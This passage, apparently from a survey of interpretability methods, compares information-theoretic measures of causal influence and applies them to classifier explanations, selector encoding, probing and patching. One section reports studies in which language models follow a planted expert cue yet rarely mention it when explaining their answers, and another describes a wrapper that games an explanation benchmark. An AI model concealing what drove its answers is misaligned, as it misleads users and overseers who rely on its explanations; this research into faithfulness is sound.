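The plain flow is 0, which violates the first postulate because the graph no longer fits the data without the arrow from α to Y. The flow that imposes β violates the third postulate because it depends on the direction of the arrow between α and β. If β influences α, this flow also shrinks towards 0 as α becomes a more accurate copy of β. They find this unsatisfactory because Y would not stay at 0 for both values of β without the arrow from α.

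A defender of plain information flow can reply that it measures a variable's total effect, and that these postulates don't suit total effects. Someone who sets α without knowing β can't change the odds of Y in the exclusive-or, so 0 is the right value for the total effect. The direction of the arrow between the causes should also matter for a total effect. In the masking example with shared causes, the same data gave a flow of 0.119 bits if β caused α and 0 if α caused β, and an experiment on α would produce those results.

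*Direct and Indirect Effects* uses the example of a birth-control pill that raises the risk of thrombosis directly but lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two influences cancel exactly, taking the pill leaves the overall risk unchanged, and any reasonable measure of its total effect should be zero. Under the fifth postulate, however, the set of all arrows in the graph can have zero strength only if every arrow does.

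The measure based on cutting arrows can also miss causes that act together. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a sender copies a fair bit into several wires, and the receiver takes the majority value. With three wires, cutting any one changes nothing because the other two still agree. Each arrow into the receiver therefore has zero strength, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit. Looking at the total effect of one cause misses a different kind of joint influence, the exclusive-or.

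### From bits to differences in probability

Bits are hard to interpret, and a user will often want to know how much a cause changes the probability of an outcome. For a binary cause and a binary outcome, the mutual information limits the size of that change. Let π be the share of cases with α = 1, and let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of Y = 1 when someone sets α to 1 or 0. Across all cases, the probability of Y = 1 is

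p̄ = π p₁ + (1 − π) p₀

Without confounding, the mutual information is an average of two relative entropies:

I(α;Y) = π D(p₁ ‖ p̄) + (1 − π) D(p₀ ‖ p̄)

Here D(p ‖ q) compares two binary distributions with probabilities p and q of the outcome 1. Pinsker's inequality states that, in nats, D(p ‖ q) is at least 2(p − q)². The two differences needed are

p₁ − p̄ = (1 − π) ACE and p₀ − p̄ = −π ACE

Substituting them gives

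I(α;Y) ≥ 2 [ π (1 − π)² + (1 − π) π² ] ACE² = 2π(1 − π) ACE²

A value in bits must be multiplied by 0.693 before using this formula. For a given mutual information, the inequality puts an upper limit on the size of the average causal effect.

A lower limit comes from a simple thought experiment. Suppose p₁ is larger than p₀. A machine could produce the same probabilities by copying α in a share ACE of cases, chosen at random, and ignoring α in the rest. An observer who knew which cases were copies would learn h(π) bits about α from each of them and nothing from the others. An observer who sees only Y can't learn more than that, so in bits

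I(α;Y) ≤ |ACE| h(π)

If p₁ is smaller than p₀, the machine inverts α instead of copying it, and the limit is the same. The table applies both limits to earlier examples.

| Example | π | Mutual information | Limits on the size of the ACE | True ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of a noisy copy | 0.5 | 0.173 bits | 0.17 to 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Needle that drives the storm | 0.5 | 0.531 bits | 0.53 to 0.86 | 0.80 |
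| Watermark | 0.01 | 0.010 bits | 0.12 to 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Perfect copy of a rare cause | 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 1 | 1 |

The same 0.01 bits would mean an effect of at most 0.12 if the cause were present half the time. To interpret the number, a user therefore needs to know at least how often the cause occurs.

Even then, the same average causal effect can correspond to different amounts of mutual information, because relative entropy is more sensitive to changes in probability near 0 or 1. With π = 0.5, an average causal effect of 0.1 corresponds to 0.007 bits if the probability of the outcome rises from 0.45 to 0.55, and to 0.052 bits if it rises from 0 to 0.1.

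The limits apply to the size of the effect, not its sign. Swapping p₁ and p₀ in the noisy-copy example would leave the mutual information at 0.173 bits, but setting α to 1 would then make Y = 1 less likely instead of more likely.

If the outcome has more than two values, an intervention may leave its mean unchanged. Suppose Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability when α is 0, and always 0 when α is 1. The mean is 0 for both settings, so the average causal effect is 0. But if both settings are equally common, the mutual information between α and Y is 1 bit. Simoes and colleagues reject the average causal effect as a measure of control because an intervention can reduce uncertainty about the outcome without changing its mean.

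Mutual information also stays the same under an invertible recoding of α, in which each old value corresponds to exactly one new value. Every value keeps its frequency and its distribution of outputs, so the average is over the same terms. This is convenient when the units of α are arbitrary. But recoding several factors together can redistribute the information among them, even if the recoding is invertible.

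For example, in the linear classifier with a normal of length 2, an α factor along the normal shares 0.539 bits with the output, and a second factor at right angles to it shares 0 bits. After both factors are rotated by 45°, each alone shares 0.213 bits. The pair shares 0.539 bits in both cases, and the generated data have the same distribution. Both terms of the objective are therefore unchanged by the rotation, which becomes a problem when someone tries to name the individual factors.

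### Effects of particular settings and paths

*Direct and Indirect Effects* keeps the units of information theory but measures the effect of one setting at a time. Its specific total effect of setting α to a is the relative entropy inside the definition of information flow:

D( p(Y | do(a)) ‖ Σ p(a′) p(Y | do(a′)) )

Suppose a cause α is present 1% of the time and its effect is a perfect copy of it. Setting α to 1 has a specific total effect of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Setting α to 0 has a specific total effect of 0.0145 bits, because α is nearly always 0 already. Weighting each effect by how often α takes that value gives the information flow, 0.081 bits.

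The paper applies these measures to the El Niño-Southern Oscillation, a recurring climate pattern in the tropical Pacific. Its two phases had asymmetric effects on land temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of North America. An average over both phases does not show this asymmetry.

A conditional form of the measure can show where in a chain an unusual outcome began, because it is small for a step that only continues what was already likely to happen. In one of the paper's examples, a first person passes a binary message to a second, who passes it to a third, with the same small chance of an error at each step. With a 1% error rate, the effect of the second person's action, given the original message, is only 0.004 bits if they pass the message on correctly, but 5.5 bits if they flip it.

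The paper also separates direct from indirect effects. For the direct effect, the intermediate variable keeps the values it would have under the intervention, while the direct input from the cause varies as usual. For the indirect effect, the direct input stays at the chosen setting and the intermediate variable varies as usual. In both cases, relative entropy measures how far the resulting distribution is from the distribution under the intervention.

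In the masking example in which α causes β, the probability of Y = 1 is 0.5 for either setting of α, so the specific total effect is 0. For α = +1, letting only the direct input vary gives a probability of 0.3, and letting only β vary gives 0.7. The direct and indirect effects are each 0.126 bits. They do not add up to the total even though they cancel, because relative entropies are never negative.

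A direct effect can also be defined by holding β at a fixed value and averaging over the possible values. If β lies on a path from α to Y, the arrow's strength and the flow that imposes β are both averages of this kind. Arrow strength weights each combination of α and β by how often it occurs, whereas the flow weights it as if α and β were independent. In the masking example, the arrow strength is 0.143 bits and the flow is 0.172 bits. The paper defines the effect separately for each value of the intermediate variable, on the grounds that it is unclear which frequencies are appropriate.

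### Control over the outcome

Someone who wants to control an outcome may care more about how certain it becomes than about how much its distribution changes. Simoes and colleagues designed causal information gain, discussed earlier with the data-processing inequality, for this purpose:

gain = H(Y) − Σ q(x) H(Y | do(x))

Here q(x) is how often the user applies each setting, and Simoes and colleagues call the sum causal entropy. Their example is an ice-cream shop that wants to control its sales. Warm weather increases both sales and the number of people wearing shorts, while advertising affects only sales. The mutual information with sales is 0.56 bits for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so a shop that relied on it would choose to intervene on shorts. The causal information gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising. The two measures are equal for advertising because nothing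 confounds its relationship with sales.

Information flow also subtracts causal entropy, but from the uncertainty about Y across the experiment rather than the uncertainty before any intervention. In an example by Simoes and colleagues, X and a noise variable are independent fair bits, and Y is their sum. The uncertainty about Y is 1.5 bits before any intervention and 1 bit after X is set to either value, so the gain is 0.5 bits however often the experimenter chooses each value. If the experimenter sets X to 1 in a third of trials, the uncertainty across the experiment is 1.459 bits, so the flow is 0.459 bits.

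The gain can also be negative. Suppose α is 0 in 99% of cases, and Y is 0 whenever α is 0 and a coin toss whenever α is 1. Without intervention, the uncertainty about Y is only 0.045 bits. Always setting α to 1 raises it to 1 bit, so the gain is −0.955 bits. A measure of control should reflect this loss of predictability.

An intervention can have an effect even when its gain is zero. In an example from *Direct and Indirect Effects*, an outcome normally occurs with probability 0.2, and setting the cause to 1 raises the probability to 0.8. The outcome is equally uncertain at both probabilities, so the gain is 0, although the specific total effect is 1.2 bits. Someone deciding which variable to intervene on would usually want to know about an effect of this size.

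### Causal specificity

Philosophers of science developed similar measures of how finely a cause controls its effect, a property called causal specificity. A keyboard's power switch and its keys both influence what appears on the screen, but the keys determine which character appears. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) proposed an information-theoretic measure of specificity and applied it to a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA, comparing the DNA sequence with other factors. The paper showed that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states, so it depends on frequencies, as in the rare-cause example.

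According to Simoes and colleagues, the philosophers' measure of specificity is the causal information gain when every setting is equally likely. Simoes and colleagues also dispute a later claim by some of these philosophers that causation is equivalent to nonzero specificity. Nonzero specificity does imply a causal effect, but specificity can be zero even when there is an effect, because the effect can leave the average uncertainty unchanged.

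A further disagreement concerns the meaning of the word. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that "specificity" covers two concepts and that existing measures mostly capture only one of them. One concept is the range of different effects a cause can produce, which mutual information measures. The other is how closely the relation approaches a one-to-one match between settings and effects. For this Bourrat uses the variation of information,

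H(X | Y) + H(Y | X)

which is zero when each setting has exactly one effect and each effect comes from exactly one setting.

| Cause, with all settings equally likely | Mutual information | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with 2 positions and 2 effects | 1 bit | 0 |
| 32 keys, each with its own character | 5 bits | 0 |
| 64 keys, two for each of 32 characters | 5 bits | 1 bit |

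The switch has a narrow range but a one-to-one relation, while the 64 keys have a wide range and some redundancy. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) uses both quantities to separate causes that merely allow an effect from causes that determine what form it takes.

### Choosing a measure

The next table lists the question each measure is suited to and the measure's value for α in the two examples that began this section. In the first example, Y copies a cause that is present 1% of the time. In the second, Y is the exclusive-or of two fair bits.

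| Measure | Question | Rare cause | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information or flow | How much does the usual variation in α affect Y? | 0.081 bits | 0 |
| Channel capacity | How much could α affect Y at best? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Average causal effect | How far does switching α from 0 to 1 move the mean of Y? | 1 | 0 |
| Arrow strength | How much would change if Y stopped receiving α directly? | 0.081 bits | 1 bit |
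| Specific total effect | How far does setting α to 1 move Y from its usual course? | 6.64 bits | 0 |
| Causal information gain | How much more certain does setting α to 1 make Y? | 0.081 bits | 0 |
| Variation of information | How far are α and Y from a one-to-one match? | 0 | 2 bits |

For the classifier method, mutual information suits a user who wants to know which factors account for most of the variation in the output over typical pictures. A user looking for rare features that can change a classification, such as the watermark, would do better to examine the specific effects of unusual settings. Finding features that work only in combination would also require varying several factors together.

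## From an effect of the latent variable to what the classifier relies on

All of these measures describe the effect of α on the generator and classifier combined, but users usually want to know about the classifier alone. When they see the loops of a 3 close as α increases and the output change to 8 at the same time, they conclude that the classifier relies on the loops, but that conclusion needs four premises.

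1. α affects the output of the generator and classifier together.
2. The generator covers the pictures that matter.
3. α corresponds to the property that viewers say it represents.
4. No other property that the classifier could detect changes along with it.

The equality between mutual information and information flow supports only the first premise. That premise is secure in the classifier method because a computer draws α at random. Since α can affect the output only through the picture, the classifier must respond to some property of the generated pictures that α changes. The other three premises are needed to identify that property.

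### Pictures the generator leaves out

The training objective of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues rewards the generator for producing samples that resemble the data, but the generator can reproduce most of the data and still omit something the classifier uses. If 1% of the pictures carry a watermark and the generator never draws one, no factor will show any effect of watermarks, and a user may wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use them.

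One defence of the second premise is that an omission makes an explanation incomplete but not false. If closing the loops in a generated picture changes the output, the classifier responds to that change, even if it also responds to other things. Users can also look for omissions by running the classifier on each real picture and on the generator's reconstruction of it. If the two outputs differ, the reconstruction has lost or added something that affects the classifier's output. This check needs no labels, but it can only find problems in pictures that someone has collected.

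### A factor called "shape" that also moves a watermark

Suppose a collection of images contains equal numbers of circles and squares, and every square carries a faint watermark from the agency that supplied it. The classifier relies only on the watermark. A generator trained on this collection learns a factor α that turns a circle without a watermark into a watermarked square. People who watch the image change notice the shape and call the factor "shape".

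I(α;Y) and the information flow are both 1 bit, because setting α determines the output. Randomising α would lower the classifier's accuracy on real pictures to 50%, while randomising any other factor would leave it unchanged. The explanation "the classifier goes by shape" therefore passes both of the quantitative tests that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran on pictures of clothes. But it is wrong, because a stamped circle would get the same answer as a stamped square. α is the confounder of shape and output, as it was for the two copied features in the earlier example, and no confounder connects α itself to the output.

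Real classifiers use such accidents. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, mention research showing that detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays can depend on signals unrelated to the body.

More varied data help only a little. Suppose 90% of the squares and 10% of the circles carry the watermark. If α sets the shape, the watermark usually changes with it, and I(α;Y) is 0.531 bits. If α sets the watermark, I(α;Y) is 1 bit. The objective therefore favours the second arrangement, which is an advantage of the method, because it selects for what the classifier uses rather than what people find striking. But the generator also has to reproduce the correlation using independent factors. When α adds a watermark, the share of squares must rise from 10% to 90%, so in at least 80% of pictures viewers will still see a circle become a square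 as the output changes.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues could answer that they never claimed the third premise. They write that they seek only to separate the factors relevant to the classifier from the irrelevant ones, not to find a one-to-one correspondence between factors and meaningful features. That defence is sound, but it leaves users without much of what they want. The first NeurIPS reviewer complained that α is "un-nameable" and that users would still find it hard to explain the classifier's decision. Without a name for α, users get a series of pictures and still have to work out which of the visible changes matters.

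The fourth premise is still plausible for some tasks. A second property is unlikely to go unnoticed in small greyscale pictures of a 3 and an 8, but it could easily do so in a medical scan.

### Factors that training cannot pin down

The problem can persist even when shape and watermark are independent in the data. We can see this by comparing two generators when all four combinations are equally common. In both, α sets the watermark, which is all the classifier reads.

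| α | β | Generator A draws | Generator B draws | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | clean circle | clean circle | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | clean square | clean square | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | stamped circle | stamped square | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | stamped square | stamped circle | 1 |

Both generators produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. In both, the factors are independent, and the output has 1 bit of mutual information with α and 0 bits with β. The objective therefore has the same value for both generators. But with β held fixed, changing α changes only the watermark in generator A, while in generator B it also changes the shape.

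This is a small instance of a general result. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied methods that try to learn a "disentangled" representation, in which each learned factor corresponds to one real source of variation. Let z be a set of at least two independent continuous factors. Their Theorem 1 states that infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere

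∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

Under f, every new factor depends on every old one. For independent normal factors with equal variance, a suitable rotation has this property. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a normal one, rotate them, and convert them back. A second generator can take the new factors, undo f, and produce the same pictures. Therefore, no method can determine from the pictures alone which set of factors it has found.

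O'Shaughnessy and colleagues have more information to work with, because their objective also uses the classifier's outputs. A factor that blends the watermark with something irrelevant would share less information with the output, so training tends to remove such blends from α. However, the objective does not exclude generator B or prevent several α factors from mixing with each other, as in the rotation of the linear classifier's factors.

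Locatello and colleagues leave open that the task may be possible in practice, because real data have structure and a network may find some solutions more easily than others, such as generator A more easily than generator B. To test how far this helps, they trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. The encoders' average estimates of the factors were also mostly correlated with each other, even where training had made randomly sampled estimates uncorrelated. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the usual scores sometimes differ on which representations count as disentangled.

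Users can do better by drawing many pictures for each value of α instead of sliding α while everything else stays fixed. Generator B then shows both shapes at each value, but the watermark at only one. When 90% of squares carry the watermark, about a tenth of the pictures reveal the difference. When every square and no circle carries it, only a circle with the watermark or a square without it could reveal the difference, and the data contain neither.

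### Two meanings of "relies on"

A stamped circle would then be a kind of picture that never occurs in the data. Whether it is a fair test depends on what "relies on" means.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs to an algorithm. The two normally coincide, but an experimenter could change an input without changing the object. For example, a disease may cause a symptom, but inside the computer the recorded symptom causes the predicted disease. They argue that we need only consider this technical kind of causation, inside the computer, to find out what the algorithm uses, whatever the causal relations among the true features.

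They were criticising the theory behind SHAP, a software package by Lundberg and Lee that divides a prediction among the inputs. Each input receives its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The calculation requires the algorithm's expected output when only some inputs are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest. For two inputs with the first one known, they are

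conditional: E[ f(x₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁ ]

marginal: E[ f(x₁, X₂) ]

The conditional version draws the missing input from cases with a similar value of the known input. The marginal version draws it from all cases. This matches setting X₁ and leaving X₂ alone, so the marginal version equals E[Y | do(x₁)]. Lundberg and Lee's theory called for the conditional version, and their software used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the theory should have called for the marginal version.

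Their example is an algorithm that ignores its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, applied to two fair bits that are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the expected output is 0.5 before either bit is known. Under the conditional version, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expectation to 1 if x₂ comes first and adds nothing if it comes second. The second input therefore receives an average credit of 0.25, half of the total, even though the algorithm never uses it. Under the marginal version, its credit is 0.

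If x₁ is the watermark and x₂ is the shape, the conditional version gives the shape half the credit. Changing α has a similar flaw, because it changes the shape and watermark together, as they occur in the data. The only test that could separate the two is to change one without the other, and the requirement that altered pictures stay within the data rules that out.

The case for that requirement is that an algorithm's behaviour on unnatural inputs may reveal nothing of interest. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, object that methods such as SHAP and LIME draw missing features independently and so produce inputs unlike the training data, on which the model could return anything. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that this can make a common score for explanations of text classifiers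 misleading. The score is the fall in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. They added a wrapper that detects such deletions and then returns whatever answer improves the score. On film reviews, the wrapper raised one method's score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's predictions or the highlighted words on normal reviews. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, more than any of the real methods scored without it.

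This objection doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues' definition, since the wrapped classifier really does respond to deletions. It does show that a user may not care. In the watermark case, a classifier that relies on shape and one that relies on watermarks give identical outputs on every picture in the collection. The claim that this one relies on watermarks is a prediction about altered pictures, which matters if such pictures might turn up later, for instance because the agency stops adding watermarks.

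An intervention on the world is different again. If someone replaces a circular object with a square one before the photograph is taken, the result depends on why squares carry watermarks.

| Intervention | Does the output change? |
|---|---|
| Change α in the generator | yes |
| Redraw only the shape in the picture | no |
| Replace the object, if the agency stamps every square | yes |
| Replace the object, if the agency stamps its own pictures and merely happens to sell squares | no |

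The classifier is the same in all four rows. An engineer checking whether it will fail on new data should ask about its inputs. A person who wants a different decision has to act on the world, and predicting the result of that action requires a causal graph of the world.

### Decisions with dependent inputs

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) give the explanation method such a graph and search for actual causes as defined by Halpern and Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if changing those features would change the prediction, possibly with some other features held at their actual values, and no smaller subset would be enough.

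In their illustration, a network scores a loan applicant's risk of default at 0.66, above the bank's threshold of 0.5. The applicant has negative cash flow and no unsecured exposure. Editing only the cash-flow input brings the score below the threshold. In the causal model, however, removing this applicant's negative cash flow also creates unsecured exposure, and the score stays high. Negative cash flow still counts as a cause under the definition, but only if exposure is held fixed. High expenses are a cause without that condition, since changing them alone lowers the score to 0.41.

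Their case study, published in August 2026, concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, a US food benefits program. They trained a network to flag households for reviews of benefit errors and built a causal model of its inputs from the federal eligibility rules. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the causal model. On artificial data, assuming independence recovered only 33% of the true minimal causes, and 74.3% of the causes it found were valid but contained more features than necessary.

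"Spurious" here means spurious according to the causal model, which Strobel and colleagues assume is correct. They show that changing inputs one by one to find which ones the algorithm responds to can give a misleading account of what would have led to a different decision for a real household. This doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues, who ask about the algorithm's response to its inputs.

### Selected features that encode the answer

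A latent factor comes before the output in the causal graph, so at least its effect on the output is real. Many explanations don't come before the output. *Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, in which a selector network takes the whole input and chooses a few features to display. Training maximises the mutual information I(X_S;Y) between the displayed features X_S and the model's output Y. This resembles the objective for α, but the selector's input contains everything that determines the output, so the choice of features can reveal the output even if the features themselves are irrelevant.

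Jethani and colleagues showed that this happens when L2X displays a single pixel of each handwritten digit. A second network, trained together with the selector, identified 96.0% of the digits correctly from that pixel, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel. An image has 784 pixels, so the choice of one can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits. They also proved that when the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, joint training with a penalty on the number of displayed features produces a selector that displays at most one.

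To detect such codes, they built EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on pictures with randomly hidden pixels. The hiding doesn't depend on the picture, so the pattern of visible pixels carries no information about the digit, and the evaluator has to use the pixels' values. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way. The table compares REAL-X with L2X, with a similar earlier method called INVASE, and with BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains both networks together.

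| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. On chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08.

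Puli and colleagues say that an explanation encodes if its selection of certain features gives information about the label beyond the values of those features. They measure this extra information with a conditional mutual information that is zero exactly when there is no encoding. In one of their examples, a, b and c are fair bits. The label agrees with a 90% of the time if c is 1, and with b 90% of the time if c is 0. An explanation displays a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never displays c. The displayed value alone predicts the label with 70% accuracy, but a reader who knows how the explanation chooses can reach 90%. The encoding amounts to 0.147 bits and hides the role of c.

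EVAL-X gives this explanation a better score than one that always displays c, which conceals nothing. REAL-X has the same weakness. Puli and colleagues built pictures in which a colour determines which of two animal photographs sets the label. When REAL-X was restricted to one patch, it displayed the animal that set the label and omitted the colour in every picture. Hsia and colleagues report that simple codes can achieve optimal scores under EVAL-X, while Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible score does not encode. These results are compatible because Hsia and colleagues examined measures such as accuracy, which depends only on the label that the evaluator ranks first, whereas the proof concerns the probability the evaluator assigns to the label.

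As a remedy, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. They applied the resulting score to the language model Llama 3, which was asked to judge short film reviews and select every word its judgment depended on. Each review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

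Access to the label makes the problem worse. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found that when methods explain the true class, a few selected features can predict that class better than the whole input does, because the selection leaks the label.

### What drives a model's account of itself

A written explanation can share a lot of information with an answer just by containing that answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) examines how useful one model's written reasoning is to another, and one version of its score gives no credit once the answer has appeared in the text. On mathematics problems, almost half of the leaks its detector matched were boxed final answers.

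If a text T depends only on the answer Y, the mutual information I(T;Y) can be as high as the entropy of Y, even though T contains nothing about why the model gave that answer. A better test is to fix the answer and vary its cause. This measures what Ay and Polani call the information flow from the cause to the text, with the answer imposed. The flow is zero if the text depends only on the answer.

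*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a test of this kind. Each multiple-choice question begins with a sentence attributing a wrong option to a domain expert. Across 2,116 questions and three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they chose that option, the models mentioned the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations.

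When an explanation doesn't mention the cue, the computation that writes the explanation may never use the cue, or it may use the cue without naming it. Counting mentions cannot show which happened. For example, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts reasoning into a model's trace and sorts the model's later explanations into disclosures, fabrications and evasions. Counting these measures how honest the model is about a known influence, but not whether the computation that writes the explanation used that influence.

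Eftekharizadeh therefore keeps the answer fixed, changes the option named by the cue, and intervenes on the network's internal state. The main test is to find a direction in that state that reveals the named option, then erase or replace the state along it. If the explanation uses the cue, its next word should shift toward what it would be under the other cue. The control repeats the whole procedure with scrambled cue labels, and a result counts only if the control reproduces clearly less than half of the effect.

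The Llama-3.2-3B results show why the control matters. The direction predicted differences between cues almost perfectly, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But the scrambled procedure reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the cue named. The intervention had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B and a negligible one in Qwen3-8B. A smaller model tested later, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test on one of the measures, but the real and scrambled interventions changed its internal state by different amounts, which could explain why it passed.

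Eftekharizadeh acknowledges another limit of the design. Because the answer stays the same, changing the option the expert names also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer, so an effect could come from the agreement alone. Under the proposal, a failure counts as "not established" rather than as proof that the explanation ignores the cue, because the cue could influence the explanation by a route that nobody tested.

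Another approach is to build in the causal connection during training. In *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes explanations for a classifier of images and text, and a copy of part of the classifier has to recover the original prediction from the language model's output. Training swaps some internal values between inputs, in both the classifier and the copy, and requires the two to respond the same way. The proof that the explainer matches the classifier's causal structure uses a lemma that, under this training, the language model and the layer that condenses its output reproduce the classifier's internal representation exactly.

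Even a copy that reproduces the classifier exactly could rely on the same trick as the single pixel. The copy reads the language model's scores for every possible word, summed over the whole text, and these numbers could encode the representation in a form no reader would recognise. The language model learned its wording from explanations that people found plausible. A stricter test would edit the stated reason in the text and check whether the copy's prediction changes as the classifier's does when its input is changed in the same way.

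## Information inside a network that the output does or does not depend on

Researchers with access to a network's internals can examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, instead of relying on its written explanations. They often find that a simple model can predict some property of the input from a few of these numbers with high accuracy. But an activation can have high mutual information with the output, or with a property of the input, even if the output doesn't depend on it. For example, if a network's task is to count objects, it may be possible to predict how many objects a picture contains from some of its activations even if the network doesn't use them to count.

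### Routes around an activation

In this section, H stands for an activation or a group of activations, not for entropy. The input X determines H, and H may influence the output Y. This would be a chain if nothing else connected X to Y. But a network computes many activations side by side, and the others also respond to the input and feed the output:

H ← X → other activations → Y

This is a back-door path in which the input confounds H and Y. Transformers have such paths at every layer. Each layer adds its results to a running total (the residual stream) instead of replacing it, so information can bypass any single component.

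Observing H also gives information about the input, and so about these other activations, whereas setting H does not.

For example, suppose a network is shown circles and squares equally often. Two of its activations, H and R, are both +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The network outputs "square" with probability 0.5 + 0.1H + 0.3R, so it gives this answer for 90% of squares and 10% of circles. The shape can be read perfectly from either H or R, and each shares 0.531 bits with the answer. But setting H to +1 for every picture makes the average probability of "square" 0.6, and setting it to −1 makes it 0.4. The flow from H to the answer is 0.029 bits. The flow from R is 0.278 bits, almost ten times as much.

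### Complete bottlenecks

The chain X → H → Y holds if H is a complete bottleneck, meaning that every route from the input to the output passes through it. Then no back-door path connects H to Y, so their mutual information equals the information flow from H to Y. In the example, H and R together form a complete bottleneck, and the flow from the pair is 0.531 bits. In a transformer, H is a complete bottleneck if it includes the whole residual stream between two layers, at every position in the text or picture.

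Unfortunately, the equality doesn't help to locate a computation. If the input fully determines H, and Y depends on the input only through H, then

I(H;Y) = I(X;Y)

H does not appear on the right-hand side, so every complete bottleneck, from the first layer to the last, has the same mutual information with the output. Only parts of a layer can differ in their mutual information with the output, and for those parts the equality can fail.

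A complete bottleneck can also contain information that does not affect the output. If a layer records both colour and shape but later layers use only shape, the layer's activations will still contain information about colour, even though colour has no effect on the output. The equality applies to the layer as a whole, not to each property stored in it.

### What probes, ablation and patching estimate

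A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Its accuracy on new examples gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the property. For a property that half the inputs have, the bound is 1 bit minus the entropy of the probe's error rate, so 90% accuracy implies at least 0.531 bits. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a different probe might find it.

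Ablation is an intervention with a single setting. It removes an activation, for instance by replacing it with zero or its average, and measures how the output changes.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on a source input and records H, then runs it on a target input with H replaced by the recorded value. If the source and target are random draws, the mutual information between the inserted values and the resulting outputs estimates the information flow I(H→Y). To get the strength of the arrow from H to Y, as Janzing and colleagues define it, the experimenter instead compares each target's normal output with its average output over many random sources. Most experimenters, however, choose a source and a target that differ in one respect and report how much the output changes.

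The table applies these methods to a picture of a square, for which the network normally answers "square" with probability 0.9.

| Activation | Probe accuracy for shape | Mutual information with the answer | Information flow | "Square" after setting to zero | "Square" after patching from a circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100% | 0.531 bits | 0.029 bits | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| R | 100% | 0.531 bits | 0.278 bits | 0.6 | 0.3 |
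| H and R | 100% | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The probe and the mutual information don't distinguish H from R, but both interventions do. Interventions can still miss information that the output depends on when a network keeps spare copies of it. In the earlier example of a receiver that takes the majority of three wires, ablating any one wire would not change the output.

### Amnesic probing

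*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of what networks' activations contain. Critics soon asked what the catalogue proved. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) reviews several of their controls. In one, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict it. Voita and Titov later found that accuracy at one layer was 97.5% on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on random labels. If an activation identifies a word, high accuracy on random labels is unsurprising, because the activation has high mutual information with anything that depends only on the word, including a label that someone made up after the network was trained.

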